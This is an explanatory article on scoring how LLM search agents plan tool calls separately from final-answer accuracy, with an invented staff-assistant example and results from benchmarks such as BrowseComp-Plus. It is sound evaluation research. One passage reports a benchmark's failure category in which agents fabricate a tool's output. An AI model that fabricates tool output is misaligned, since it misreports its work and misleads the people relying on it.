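# Scoring how LLM agents plan their tool calls, separately from their final answers

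## What an agent's trajectory is and why it is scored apart from the answer

An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading the results in a loop until it answers. Search agents use this loop to answer questions from the web, a document store or a company's mail. Developers mostly measure them by answer accuracy, the share of tasks on which the final answer is correct. Users care about accuracy, and it is easy to compute, but it depends on many other things besides the agent's choice of tool calls. Researchers who want to know how well an agent plans therefore score the calls separately.

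### The loop, the tools and the record

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the loop into steps. An application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The application, not the model, runs the tool's code and sends back the output. The model then either answers or makes another call. Developers often cap the number of rounds so that the loop ends even if the agent never gives a final answer.

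The model receives only a tool's definition, not its inner workings. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a definition includes a name, a description, and a schema that sets out the expected parameters, which are named inputs such as a query text or a date. In OpenAI's example, a tool called get_weather has two parameters: "location", which takes free text, and "units", which accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit". A tool call consists of the tool's name and values for its parameters. Checking a call against the schema catches some mistakes, such as a request for the temperature in kelvin, but not a request for the weather in Paris when the user asked about Lyon.

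Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trajectory as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the reasoning, and distinguishes it from the outcome. If a flight-booking agent writes that it has booked the flight, that message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a sequence (τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂, …), where τ is a stretch of reasoning, a is an action and o is what the tool returned. The last action is the answer, unless the run hits a limit first. Scoring tool calls uses the ordered list of calls, with their results where the tools actually ran.

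The plan is the set of calls an agent intends to make, with their order and parameters. Some agents write the plan out in advance; others show it only through the calls they make. A reference plan lists the calls that the evaluation's designers count as correct.

### An example

The following case is invented. A company gives its staff a search assistant with four tools.

| Tool | What it searches | Parameters |
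|---|---|---|
| search_people | The staff directory, including who manages whom | name |
| search_email | Company mail | query, from, after, before |
| search_docs | Internal documents | query, author |
| web_search | The public web | query |

An employee asks what budget Maya Chen's manager approved for the Lisbon office in March 2026. The reference plan has three calls:

- **A:** search_people(name = "Maya Chen")
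- **B:** search_email(query = "Lisbon office budget", from = the manager, after = 1 March 2026, before = 1 April 2026)
- **C:** search_docs(query = "Lisbon office budget", author = the manager)

The question doesn't include the manager's name, so B and C both depend on A's output. They don't depend on each other, so they can run in either order or at the same time.

The agent does something slightly different:

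1. search_people(name = "Maya Chen")
2. web_search(query = "Lisbon office budget")
3. search_docs(query = "Lisbon budget 2026", author = the manager)
4. search_email(query = "Lisbon office budget", from = the manager, after = 1 March 2026)

The agent added a web search that is unlikely to find an internal approval, reworded the document query, and left the end date off the email search. It also searched the documents before the email, which does no harm.

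Suppose the manager approved €240,000 by email on 12 March, the document search finds only a draft without an approved figure, and the agent answers from the first email in its results. Whether the final answer is right then depends on which email the mail server returns first.

| What the email index holds | Answer after the agent's calls | Answer after the reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| The March approval | €240,000 (right) | €240,000 (right) |
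| The March approval, and a June email raising the budget to €310,000, which ranks first | €310,000 (wrong) | €240,000 (right) |
| Neither email, because an import failed | No figure | No figure |

The agent makes the same four calls in every row. When the index holds only the March email, the missing end date doesn't affect the answer, so a flawed search gets full marks for answer accuracy. After the failed import, even a faultless plan scores zero. The flaw in the plan leads to a wrong answer only in the June email case, and even there a careful reader would have noticed the date on the message.

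### What else goes into an answer

A final answer depends on the plan, the tools, the agent's reading of the results, and what the model already knew. Researchers have measured all of these in search agents, often with BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators have marked which documents matter for each question.

The plan makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever, the part of a search tool that picks documents for a query. On average, the weakest agent's searches found 52.0% of the documents from which one could derive the answer, and the strongest agent's found 78.7%. Since the agents also searched the same collection, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' queries.

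Tools alone can make an answer wrong. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, point out that an agent's score on the live web can change because the search service changed, even if the agent did not. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) includes a harsher test, similar to the failed import above. It removed every document supporting the correct answer from the BrowseComp-Plus index but left the search tool working. Six models then solved an average of 6.2% of the questions, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Without tools, they had solved 26.1%. The missing documents explain why searching didn't help, but not why it lowered the scores. The agents likely abandoned correct guesses after reading misleading documents, which is an error in reading.

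Agents can also answer incorrectly after finding the evidence they need. Liu and colleagues sort wrong answers into "retrieval gaps", where the agent never found a document containing the answer, and "utilization gaps", where it found one but still got the question wrong. Utilization gaps made up 36% to 52% of errors, depending on the agent. Besides comprehension failures, they include runs that ended without any answer and some answers that were correct in substance but badly formatted.

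Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, isolated reading more cleanly by taking search away. They gave four models passages that contained the answer. In some runs, they first placed the model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation, stated with confidence. This lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16.1 percentage points with the same passages. In a separate test, Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start but could also search. In 19 of 51 episodes, it still searched until its budget ran out and gave no answer. I would not call that a reading failure alone, because knowing when to stop calling tools is part of planning.

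A model can answer some questions from prior knowledge without searching. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on the same questions with and without search tools. On HotpotQA, an older set of questions that require combining several facts, it scored 94.6% with search and 89.7% without, so an agent could score around 90% without ever searching. On questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the figures were 85.0% and 52.5%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two agents with the same accuracy, one that searches and one that guesses from memory. Only the one that searches will cope with questions outside its training data. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) dealt with the problem by using a less knowledgeable model, Qwen3-32B, to write the answers. Without retrieval, Qwen3-32B gave an exactly matching answer to 18.58% of the test questions, compared with 36.65% for DeepSeek.

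Scoring the calls does not entirely remove the effect of prior knowledge, because an agent that already suspects the answer can write a better query. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, more than half of each model's queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their retrieval measure cannot separate search skill from the advantage of prior knowledge.

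### From grading answers to grading calls

Early benchmarks for tool use often graded the outcome of a run. *ToolLLM* (2023) reported a pass rate, the share of instructions that an agent completed, and ToolQA emphasized answer accuracy. Others, such as API-Bank, checked whether individual calls were correct. From 2023, T-Eval and *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) scored the separate steps of tasks that need several tools.

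Newer evaluations often report answer and trajectory results side by side. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) has separate groups of metrics for answer quality, tool behavior, and agreement with a reference trajectory. *ToolFailBench* (2026) replaces the single pass rate with named failures: skipping a tool, ignoring its result, fabricating its output, or calling it unnecessarily. The best of 19 models used its tools cleanly in 86.33% of cases.

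Anthropic warns in a guide that tests requiring a particular sequence of calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. It advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced. This is a serious objection to a reference plan that allows only one route, but a much weaker one to scoring calls in general. The same guide includes a sample grader that requires a customer-support agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. Also, if only the product is graded, a developer can't tell whether a failure came from a bad search or a bad index.

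### Precision, recall and F1

Evaluators compare an agent's calls with a reference plan using precision and recall, two measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a call in the plan, and recall is the share of the plan's calls that the agent made.

Take a reference plan with five calls and an agent that makes four, three of which match. Its precision is 3/4 = 0.75 and its recall is 3/5 = 0.60. F1 combines them into one number:

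F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. This matters because an agent can raise its recall just by calling every tool. If it makes 50 calls and covers all five in the reference plan, its recall is 1.0 and its precision is 0.10. An ordinary average would give it 0.55, while F1 gives it 0.18.

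Papers use different names for these metrics. *Tool Learning in the Wild* (2024) reports a "Correct Path Rate", which serves as recall, and a "Correct Tool Precision". How an evaluation defines a match matters more than the names. In the Lisbon example, the agent's email search matches call B if only the tool's name has to agree. If every parameter must agree too, the missing end date makes the search a miss, which lowers both precision and recall.

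Precision and recall also ignore order, so shuffling the agent's calls changes neither. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several things to check, from whether the agent needed a tool at all to whether it filled in the right values, and describes planning as choosing the correct tools in an appropriate order. For a trajectory, these checks come down to which tools the agent called, in what order, and with what parameters. The needless web search falls under the first check. Under the second, the directory lookup had to come first, but documents before mail was fine. The reworded document query and the missing end date fall under the third.

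## Keeping the quality of the tools out of the score

The Lisbon agent made the same four calls against three versions of the mail index, and ended with a right answer on one, a wrong answer on another and no answer on the third. To score its planning, an evaluator has to keep the mail index from affecting the score. Researchers use five main designs for this, which differ in how much of the agent's normal work they leave intact.

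| Design | What the agent sees | What is the same for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | The question and the tool definitions | Everything, because no tool runs |
| Next call | The question, the correct calls so far and their results | The history before each call |
| Recorded or simulated results | Results from a recording or a simulator | What a given call returns |
| Shared retriever | Results from one working search tool | The retriever and the documents |
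| Agents crossed with retrievers | Results from several search tools, one per run | The documents, and the retriever within each comparison |

### Written plans

In the simplest design, the agent writes out its calls and nobody runs them. The Lisbon plan needs the manager's name before anyone has looked it up, so the agent has to write a placeholder. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) lets its models write a dollar sign and the number of an earlier step to stand for that step's result.

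Scoring a plan without running it prevents a broken index from affecting the score, but the tool definitions still matter. If the description of search_docs doesn't mention budgets, a sensible agent may leave that tool out of its plan. Prior knowledge can also affect the score, since a model that already knows who Maya Chen's manager is can skip the directory lookup.

The score also depends heavily on the reference plan. In *ADRA-Bank*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to break academic research questions into sub-tasks. Experts had written reference plans based on the structure of published papers, and an LLM judge compared each of the model's sub-tasks with each of the experts'. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 of only 28.34%, probably in part because it couldn't guess how a particular paper was organized. In one *ADRA-Bank* case, an agent's plan scored 42.86%, yet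 its final report scored 94.11% on a test of the published paper's content.

### The next call, given the correct steps so far

*GTA* (2024), a benchmark for general tool agents, has a step-by-step mode. The evaluator gives the model the first n steps of a reference trajectory and asks for step n + 1, without running any tools. A mistake at one step does not carry over to the next. In the Lisbon example, the agent would receive the directory lookup and the manager's name, and would only have to write the next search. If it left the end date off the email search, the evaluator would know where the error was.

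But the correct history reveals part of the plan. An agent that sees a completed directory lookup no longer has to realize that it needs one. Scores for single steps also look better than scores for whole tasks. An agent that gets 90% of steps right would complete a five-step task only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, if errors are independent and it never recovers from one. Real agents sometimes recover, but this design can't show it.

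An agent can also lose credit for making its calls in a different order from the reference trajectory. If the reference has the email search second, an agent that proposes the document search at that step gets no credit, although either order works.

### Recorded and simulated results

A third approach lets the agent run its own loop but replaces the live tools with stored results. This works as long as the agent's calls are in the recording. The Lisbon agent searched the documents for "Lisbon budget 2026", while a recording of the reference plan only has results for "Lisbon office budget". The evaluator could return an error, which would penalize the agent for a harmless rewording. Returning the closest recorded result would avoid this penalty, but it would also hide the missing end date in the email search. Alternatively, a language model could generate a plausible result, but it might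 invent evidence that isn't in the real index.

A deterministic simulator avoids the problem because it can compute the result of any valid call. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer multiple-choice questions with PHREEQC, a geochemistry simulator. The agent writes an input file, runs the simulation and reads the output. Zhang and colleagues later re-ran all 11,007 logged simulator calls and could compare the last output with the stored one in 5,009 runs. The two outputs matched exactly in 4,971 of those runs and differed only in the order of lines in the other 38.

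This let them hold the calls fixed and change only how the results were delivered. They froze GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions right after the first successful simulation and continued each one in two ways. In one, the simulator's report appeared directly in the conversation, cut in the middle if it was very long. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and had to open the sections it wanted. Over three repeats, accuracy averaged 71.2% with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with the table of contents. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 4.6 to 14.5 points. So two agents can make identical calls to identical tools and still get different scores because of how their software passes on the output.

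### Computed, seen and used

Zhang and colleagues also located the step at which each answer went wrong. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, they asked three things about every run:

- Did any of the agent's simulations print the correct value?
- If so, did that value reach the agent?
- If it did, did the agent answer with it?

The answers give three rates, each measured only among the runs that passed the question before it. Together with lucky answers they make up accuracy:

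accuracy = computed × seen × used + unsupported

"Unsupported" is the share of all runs that ended in a correct answer although the agent never saw the correct value. Most of these are guesses, or cases where the agent picked the option closest to a wrong result. For GPT-5.2 in ordinary runs, where nothing was frozen, the rates were:

| Delivery of the report | Computed | Seen | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
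| In the conversation | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 59.8% |
| Behind a table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 46.7% |

Changing one rate at a time shows how much each contributed to the 13.1-point loss. Lowering "computed" from 65.0% to 62.5% takes the product from 59.8% to 57.5%. Lowering "seen" as well brings it to 54.0%, and then lowering "used" brings it to 46.7%. Over half of the loss, 7.3 points, comes from answers the agent had seen but did not give. The split depends on the order of the changes. Zhang and colleagues average over all orders and allow for guessing, and attribute 7.7 points to "used" and 2.5 to "seen".

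The cause was a rounding mistake. PHREEQC prints each result in its main report, rounded to the same precision as the answer options. Agents can also define their own output file, which has more digits. With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 did not open the main report in 60.3% of runs and usually read its own file instead. The GPT models then often cut digits off instead of rounding, so a pH of 2.75065 became 2.750 when the correct option was 2.751. An instruction to round properly didn't help (the "used" rate was 81.5%), but an instruction to answer from the main report raised the rate to 98.8%.

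This is arguably a planning error, because opening a file is a tool call and the agent chose the wrong file. The formula counts it under "used", though, which makes it sound like a failure of reading. To catch the mistake, a score would have to cover file reads as well as the simulation calls.

GPT-5.4's results show why the split is useful. With the table of contents, its "computed" rate rose from 73.7% to 80.0%, but its "used" rate fell from 99.0% to 89.0%. The two changes largely cancelled out, and accuracy over all its runs changed by only 0.2 points.

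The same calculation is harder for search because the live web changes between runs. With a fixed collection of documents, "computed" could mean that a query returned a document containing the answer, if someone has marked which documents contain it.

### One retriever for every agent

An evaluation can fix the retriever and the documents but let each agent write its own queries, which keeps most of the agent's normal behavior. *LongVidSearch* (Yu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) does this for video, with 3,000 questions about 447 videos that average 26 minutes. Every agent gets the same three tools: one to search a video for clips, one to return a written caption of a clip, and one to submit the answer. Since agents read captions rather than watch the clips, differences in how well they process video also stay out of the score.

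Each question needs two, three or four separate clips. Yu and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5 try each candidate question with one clip missing, and kept the question only if GPT-5 reported every time that it had too little evidence to answer. The check removed 46.0% of candidates that were otherwise sound. Requiring several clips limits how much an agent can gain from one lucky search.

| Model | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Accuracy when given the right clips |
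|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.43% | 9.62 | 100.00% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.97% | 7.37 | 99.97% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.59% | 8.51 | 98.56% |
| GPT-4o | 19.20% | 8.53 | 99.40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.73% | 7.96 | 96.89% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and GPT-4o made almost the same number of calls, but Qwen3-VL-32B answered about 50% more questions correctly. Because the tools were identical and both models answered nearly perfectly when they had the right clips, the difference most likely comes from what they searched for and which results they followed up.

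Yu and colleagues conclude that planning the retrieval is the main bottleneck, but the ranking of the models supports the weaker claim that some plan better than others with this retriever. Planning accounts for only part of the 57.57-point gap between GPT-5's two scores, because giving the model the right clips also removes the retriever's mistakes and the need to recognize a useful clip among irrelevant ones. A weak retriever could miss a clip however well the agent words its query.

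### Several agents, several retrievers

To see how much the choice of retriever matters, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, ran ten agents with at least two retrievers each on the 830 questions and fixed document collection introduced above.

The questions come from OpenAI's BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions with answers but no list of supporting pages. Chen and colleagues gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the web for evidence. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and adding missing ones. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the answer. To make the search difficult, Chen and colleagues added pages that a web search returns for parts of each question.

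Every search returns five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). BM25, the older retriever, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns queries and documents into vectors and compares those, so it can match different wordings of the same idea.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Searches, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches, Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
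|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 23.23 | 70.12% | 21.74 |
| o3 | 49.28% | 25.93 | 63.49% | 23.97 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.67% | 19.45 | 42.89% | 18.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% | 7.44 | 28.67% | 6.04 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 11.22 | 36.14% | 10.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.54% | 10.56 | 33.01% | 9.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 10.35 | 35.42% | 8.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.34% | 9.95 | 36.75% | 9.03 |
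| Search-R1-32B | 3.86% | 1.78 | 10.36% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 0.92 | 10.36% | 0.94 |

The two weakest agents also ran with three further retrievers. Search counts are in brackets:

| Agent | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | ReasonIR-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-32B | 5.66% (1.73) | 9.40% (1.68) | 9.43% (1.74) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.10% (0.91) | 7.83% (0.89) | 9.16% (0.91) |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones do much better. The better retriever raised every agent's accuracy. When both used the same retriever, gpt-oss-120B beat Claude Opus 4, but Claude Opus 4 with the good retriever beat gpt-oss-120B with the poor one. Anyone comparing two agents that come with their own search engines could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which agent is better.

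Using the same retriever for every agent doesn't fully solve this, because the ranking depends on which retriever the evaluator picks. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro came ahead of both Claude models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a better retriever, it fell behind all four. Its lead with BM25 was only 3.5 to 4.7 points, and some of that could be chance, but it trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by 8 points with the better retriever. Planning skill doesn't seem to add the same amount to accuracy with every tool. The number of searches isn't a pure measure of planning either, since nine of the ten agents searched less with the better retriever.

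The agents' own queries still made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues entered each full question as a single BM25 query, the top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5's searches with BM25 returned about 116 results per question, counting repeats, and found 61.70% of the evidence documents. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, raising gpt-oss-120B's effort setting from low to high increased its average number of searches from 2.21 to 18.35 and its accuracy from 24.94% to 42.89%.

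Some influences remain in this design. o3, one of the agents tested, also gathered the evidence, and the final set leaves out questions for which it returned none, so the questions may suit o3. The 512-token limit holds back some agents more than others. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for reading whole documents, GPT-4.1 rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, but Qwen3-32B rose only from 10.36% to 11.69%.

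The size of the collection also matters. When Chen and colleagues expanded it from about 100,000 to 9.77 million documents, the gain Qwen3-32B got from the better retriever shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only the two weakest agents this way, so it is hard to know how the larger collection would affect GPT-5.

### Supplying the correct plan

Another way to isolate planning is to replace the agent's plan with a correct one and see how much the rest of its work improves. Guo and colleagues designed their benchmark for this. It has 200 research questions in ten fields. Each question is based on a published paper and comes with a reference plan, a list of correct sources and true-or-false statements for checking the final report.

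They divide a research agent into modules for planning, retrieval and reasoning. In the end-to-end mode, retrieval uses the agent's own plan, and reasoning uses that plan and whatever the agent retrieved. In the isolated mode, retrieval uses the reference plan, and reasoning uses the reference plan and the correct sources. If retrieval is poor with the agent's plan but good with the reference plan, the plan was at fault, and if it is poor with both, the search was at fault.

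The isolated experiments tested only planning and reasoning, not retrieval. To test reasoning, Guo and colleagues gave each model the correct plan and sources, had it write a report, and scored the report against the true-or-false statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports were 78.13% accurate and o3's were 72.43% accurate, so the models made many mistakes that neither planning nor search can explain.

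In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues gave complete agents the reference plan but left them to do their own retrieval and reasoning. Accuracy for OpenAI's deep research agent rose from 58.65% to 70.93%, and Guo and colleagues call planning a dominant bottleneck. They may be right, but there are two reasons for doubt. The retrieval scores on research papers in this experiment are all multiples of ten percentage points, which suggests a sample of only around ten papers. The reference plans also give away some of the findings. For a paper on a new concrete material, one sub-task is to summarize measurements that show "adequate strength, and controlled water absorption", and two of the test statements are about the material's strength and water absorption.

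### Plans that depend on results

One objection, mainly to written plans, is that they may test a skill agents don't need. When people search, they decide what to look up next after reading what they have found, but a written plan is made before any results arrive.

Otani and colleagues compared the two ways of working directly. Their "full-horizon" agents wrote a complete plan, ran it, and planned again only if a call failed. Their "single-step" agents chose one call at a time and read each result before choosing the next. Both had the same tools, examples and limits on calls. The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions. Four of the sets drew on structured databases, and the fifth, based on HotpotQA, drew on Wikipedia.

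Choosing one step at a time was more accurate than planning in advance in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in the other 11. The differences ranged from 9.8 points higher, for Qwen3-235B on HotpotQA, to 17.2 points lower, for Gemini 3 Flash on the GraphQ database questions. Planning in advance used fewer input tokens in every combination.

This is decent evidence that writing a plan in advance is a useful skill for questions whose structure is clear from the start. The Lisbon question, for example, clearly needs the manager's name and then two searches. But the full-horizon agents could replan after a failure, so their accuracy does not measure the first plan alone. The questions also have short, predictable chains of steps. On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, GPT-5 searched more than 20 times per question, and it could hardly have written the later queries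 before reading the earlier results. Otani and colleagues accept that step-by-step work may be better for exploratory tasks. For those tasks, testing agents with a shared retriever is much fairer than scoring a written plan.

### Tools that behave in undocumented ways

A second objection to all five designs is that the right choice of tools depends on their quality, which evaluators are trying to keep out of the score. If the company's mail index is known to be incomplete, a good planner will search the documents first. If the email tool ignores its "before" parameter, leaving out the end date doesn't change the results.

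Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) study tools like these in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*. Some tools are opaque because their documentation is missing or wrong. Others, such as search engines, are so complex that even their developers can't predict how they will handle every query. For example, Hallinan and colleagues ask two question-answering tools how long a person with flu stays contagious. One draws on online forums and the other on medical sources, but their descriptions don't include this information.

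The clearest example is a chess test in which the agent picks one of several tools to suggest each move. The tools look identical, but each runs the chess program Stockfish at a different strength. Choosing well depends only on knowing which tool is better, and the agent can learn that only by playing.

For search, Hallinan and colleagues divide the BrowseComp-Plus documents by subject and give each part its own anonymous search tool. An agent has to discover what each tool covers, such as news or academic papers, and then call the tools in a good order. The researchers compare the agent's calls with an optimal sequence for each question. On its first question, an agent can match that sequence only by luck, and if it sensibly tried each tool once, most of those calls would count as mistakes. The benchmark therefore sets aside 83 questions for learning and scores agents on the other 747.

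Tool descriptions also affect planning scores. Hallinan and colleagues had a language model study earlier runs and rewrite the descriptions, and the rewritten versions beat existing methods of improving documentation by 18.6% on average. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between agents given different descriptions of the same tools. It seems best to treat any planning score as specific to the tools and their descriptions, and to give agents practice with the tools if the descriptions are poor.

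### When a tool fails

Retrying a call after a tool fails can lower an agent's planning score even when its plan was correct. Suppose an agent follows the Lisbon reference plan exactly, but the mail server times out and the agent repeats the search. It has made four calls, but the plan contains only three, so its precision drops from 1.0 to 0.75. An evaluator can avoid this penalty by ignoring calls that returned an error.

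Empty results are harder. After the failed import, the email search returns nothing and gives no error, just as it would if the email had never existed. An agent might reasonably reword the query or remove the dates. Those calls are wrong compared with the reference plan, although a careful person would probably try them too.

Otani and colleagues restricted their tools to see how agents cope. The database tools no longer accepted near matches for names, and the Wikipedia search used one document instead of ten. Most agents lost a similar amount of accuracy whether they planned in advance or step by step. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, losing 19.0 points on HotpotQA when working step by step and 6.5 when planning in advance. GPT-5-mini had the opposite pattern, losing 6.7 points when planning in advance and gaining 1.4 when working step by step.

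With the weaker Wikipedia search, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with identical parameters in 66.9% of tasks when working step by step, compared with 13.9% when it had to write a full plan. The model and the tools were the same in both cases, so the model's ability to recover depended partly on the loop that developers had built around it. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to plan all the remaining steps leads the model to change its approach instead of retrying the last call.

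A score that mixes first attempts with retries will rank agents differently depending on how often the tools break. To avoid this, an evaluator can use recorded tool results to give every agent the same failure at the same point, then score the calls before the failure as planning and the calls after it as recovery.

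## Where the reference plan comes from and how many plans count as right

The Lisbon reference plan has three calls because its author decided that a careful assistant would search both the mail and the documents. Another author might have left out the document search, since the approval was in an email. An agent that searched only the directory and the mail would then have a recall of 1.0 instead of 0.67. Planning scores therefore depend heavily on how evaluators make their references and how many different plans they accept.

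### Ways of making a reference

Experts can write the plan by hand, as they did for Guo and colleagues' academic research questions. This suits fields where only a specialist knows the right steps, but it is slow and usually produces one expert's preferred route. Anthropic recommends preparing a reference solution for every task, because one that passes all the graders proves the task is solvable, though other solutions may exist.

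A language model can write drafts for people to check. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, sampled groups of chemistry tools that can use each other's outputs as inputs and had a model write a question that needs all of them. They then ran the tools and inspected the questions and answers by hand. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) also pairs trajectories with user questions.

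Evaluators can also extract a reference from a successful run. The run gives them a list of calls, but not which calls had to come first. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), a study of behavioral similarity between agents, infers the required order by comparing each call's parameters with the results of earlier calls. If the directory returns the manager's name and that name then appears in the "from" field of an email search, the search probably depends on the directory lookup. To reduce coincidental matches, the method ignores values shorter than three characters and uninformative words such as status labels, and an LLM judge checks the remaining matches.

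A successful run can still contain mistakes. When the mail index held only the March email, the Lisbon agent gave the right answer despite a needless web search and a missing end date. If that run became the reference plan, both flaws would count as correct, and a better agent would lose points for avoiding them.

Finally, a program can compute the reference plan from a graph showing which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to which other tools. *AgentOmnia* (2026) starts from such a graph, generates a task along with a sequence of calls consistent with the graph, and runs the calls to check that they work. Its grader doesn't require agents to follow the same order.

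### One list, several lists or a graph

The simplest reference is a single list of calls. To allow other orders, an evaluator can store several lists, or a dependency graph that records only which calls need the output of which others. The Lisbon agent searched the documents before the mail, so its order, ignoring the web search, was A, C, B.

| Form | The Lisbon reference | Accepts the order A, C, B? |
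|---|---|---|
| One list | A, B, C | No |
| Several lists | A, B, C or A, C, B | Yes |
| Dependency graph | A → B and A → C | Yes |

With two searches, it is practical to write out every acceptable list. If the question needed five independent searches after the directory lookup, there would be 5! = 120 acceptable lists, but the graph would need only five arrows.

*OrchDAG* (2025) shows how to write such a graph down. Each call has an identifier, a tool name, its parameters and a list of the calls it depends on, and a parameter can point to a named output of an earlier call. The Lisbon graph looks like this:

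| Call | Tool | Parameters | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | search_people | name = "Maya Chen" | – |
| B | search_email | query = "Lisbon office budget", from = manager returned by A, after = 1 March 2026, before = 1 April 2026 | A |
| C | search_docs | query = "Lisbon office budget", author = manager returned by A | A |

An agent may need the same tool twice, for instance to search email again with different dates. *PowerDAG* (2026), a system for analyzing electricity grids, gives each repeated call its own node in the graph, so the arrows never form a loop.

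It isn't always obvious where to draw an arrow. *ParaAgent* (2026) has an LLM judge sort pairs of tools into four classes:

- The later tool needs a value that only the earlier tool can supply.
- The later tool needs something that the earlier tool creates or changes, such as a draft that has to exist before anyone can send it.
- The tools often appear in this order, but the later one would work without the earlier one.
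- The tools are independent.

Only the first two classes are strict dependencies. The email search needs a name from the directory, so it falls in the first class. The email and document searches share the words "Lisbon office budget", but those words come from the user, and the judge is instructed not to draw an arrow between calls only because they share words.

A dependency graph allows calls to be made in different orders, but it still fixes which calls the agent must make. Suppose the company's organization chart also names Maya Chen's manager. An agent could look there instead of in the directory, and an evaluator using the graph above would count call A as missing. To accept either plan, the evaluator would need a second graph, or a larger one with several routes, which is how *AgentAbstain* (2026) represents alternative ways of reaching a goal.

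### How PlanBench-XL computes every valid plan

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a program can list all the routes. Its tools look up records for an invented retailer. Each tool takes one to five kinds of information, called datatypes, and returns one. A tool might take an order ID and return a shipment ID. Each task gives the agent some datatypes and requires it to find another. The agent sees only ordinary tool descriptions, while the program uses the datatypes to determine which tools fit together.

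A version of the Lisbon question with five tools illustrates the method. The table leaves out query texts and dates because the question supplies them.

| Tool | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| search_people | Employee's name | Manager's name |
| find_department | Employee's name | Department |
| search_chart | Department | Manager's name |
| search_email | Manager's name | Approval email |
| search_docs | Manager's name | Budget document |

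The question gives the employee's name, and the targets are the approval email and the budget document.

**Searching backward.** The program keeps a set G of datatypes it still has to obtain, which at first contains the two targets. It picks one, say the approval email, and tries every tool that returns it. Only search_email does. The program adds that tool to the plan, removes the approval email from G, and puts in whatever the tool needs that the question doesn't supply. For a tool τ and supplied datatypes D₀, the new set is

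G′ = (G \ out(τ)) ∪ (in(τ) \ D₀)

where in(τ) and out(τ) are the tool's inputs and outputs, and the backslash means "without". G now contains the budget document and the manager's name. Two tools return the manager's name, so the program follows both possibilities. A branch ends when G is empty.

**Removing redundant sets.** Both searches need the manager's name, and the program may look for it separately each time. One branch can therefore use the directory for the email search and the chart for the document search, and end up with all five tools. The program discards this set because it contains a smaller one that is enough. Two sets survive:

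- search_people, search_email, search_docs
- find_department, search_chart, search_email, search_docs

The longer set stays because it stops working if any one of its tools is missing. A set is "minimal" here if every tool in it is necessary, even if a shorter set also works.

**Listing the legal orders.** Let s be the set of datatypes obtained so far, starting with the supplied ones. A tool τ is callable if in(τ) ⊆ s, and calling it changes s to s ∪ out(τ). The program keeps every ordering in which each tool is callable when its turn comes and s ends up containing the targets. The three-tool set has 3! = 6 orderings, of which two are legal. The four-tool set has 24, of which two are legal, because only the last two searches can swap places. The complete reference therefore has four plans.

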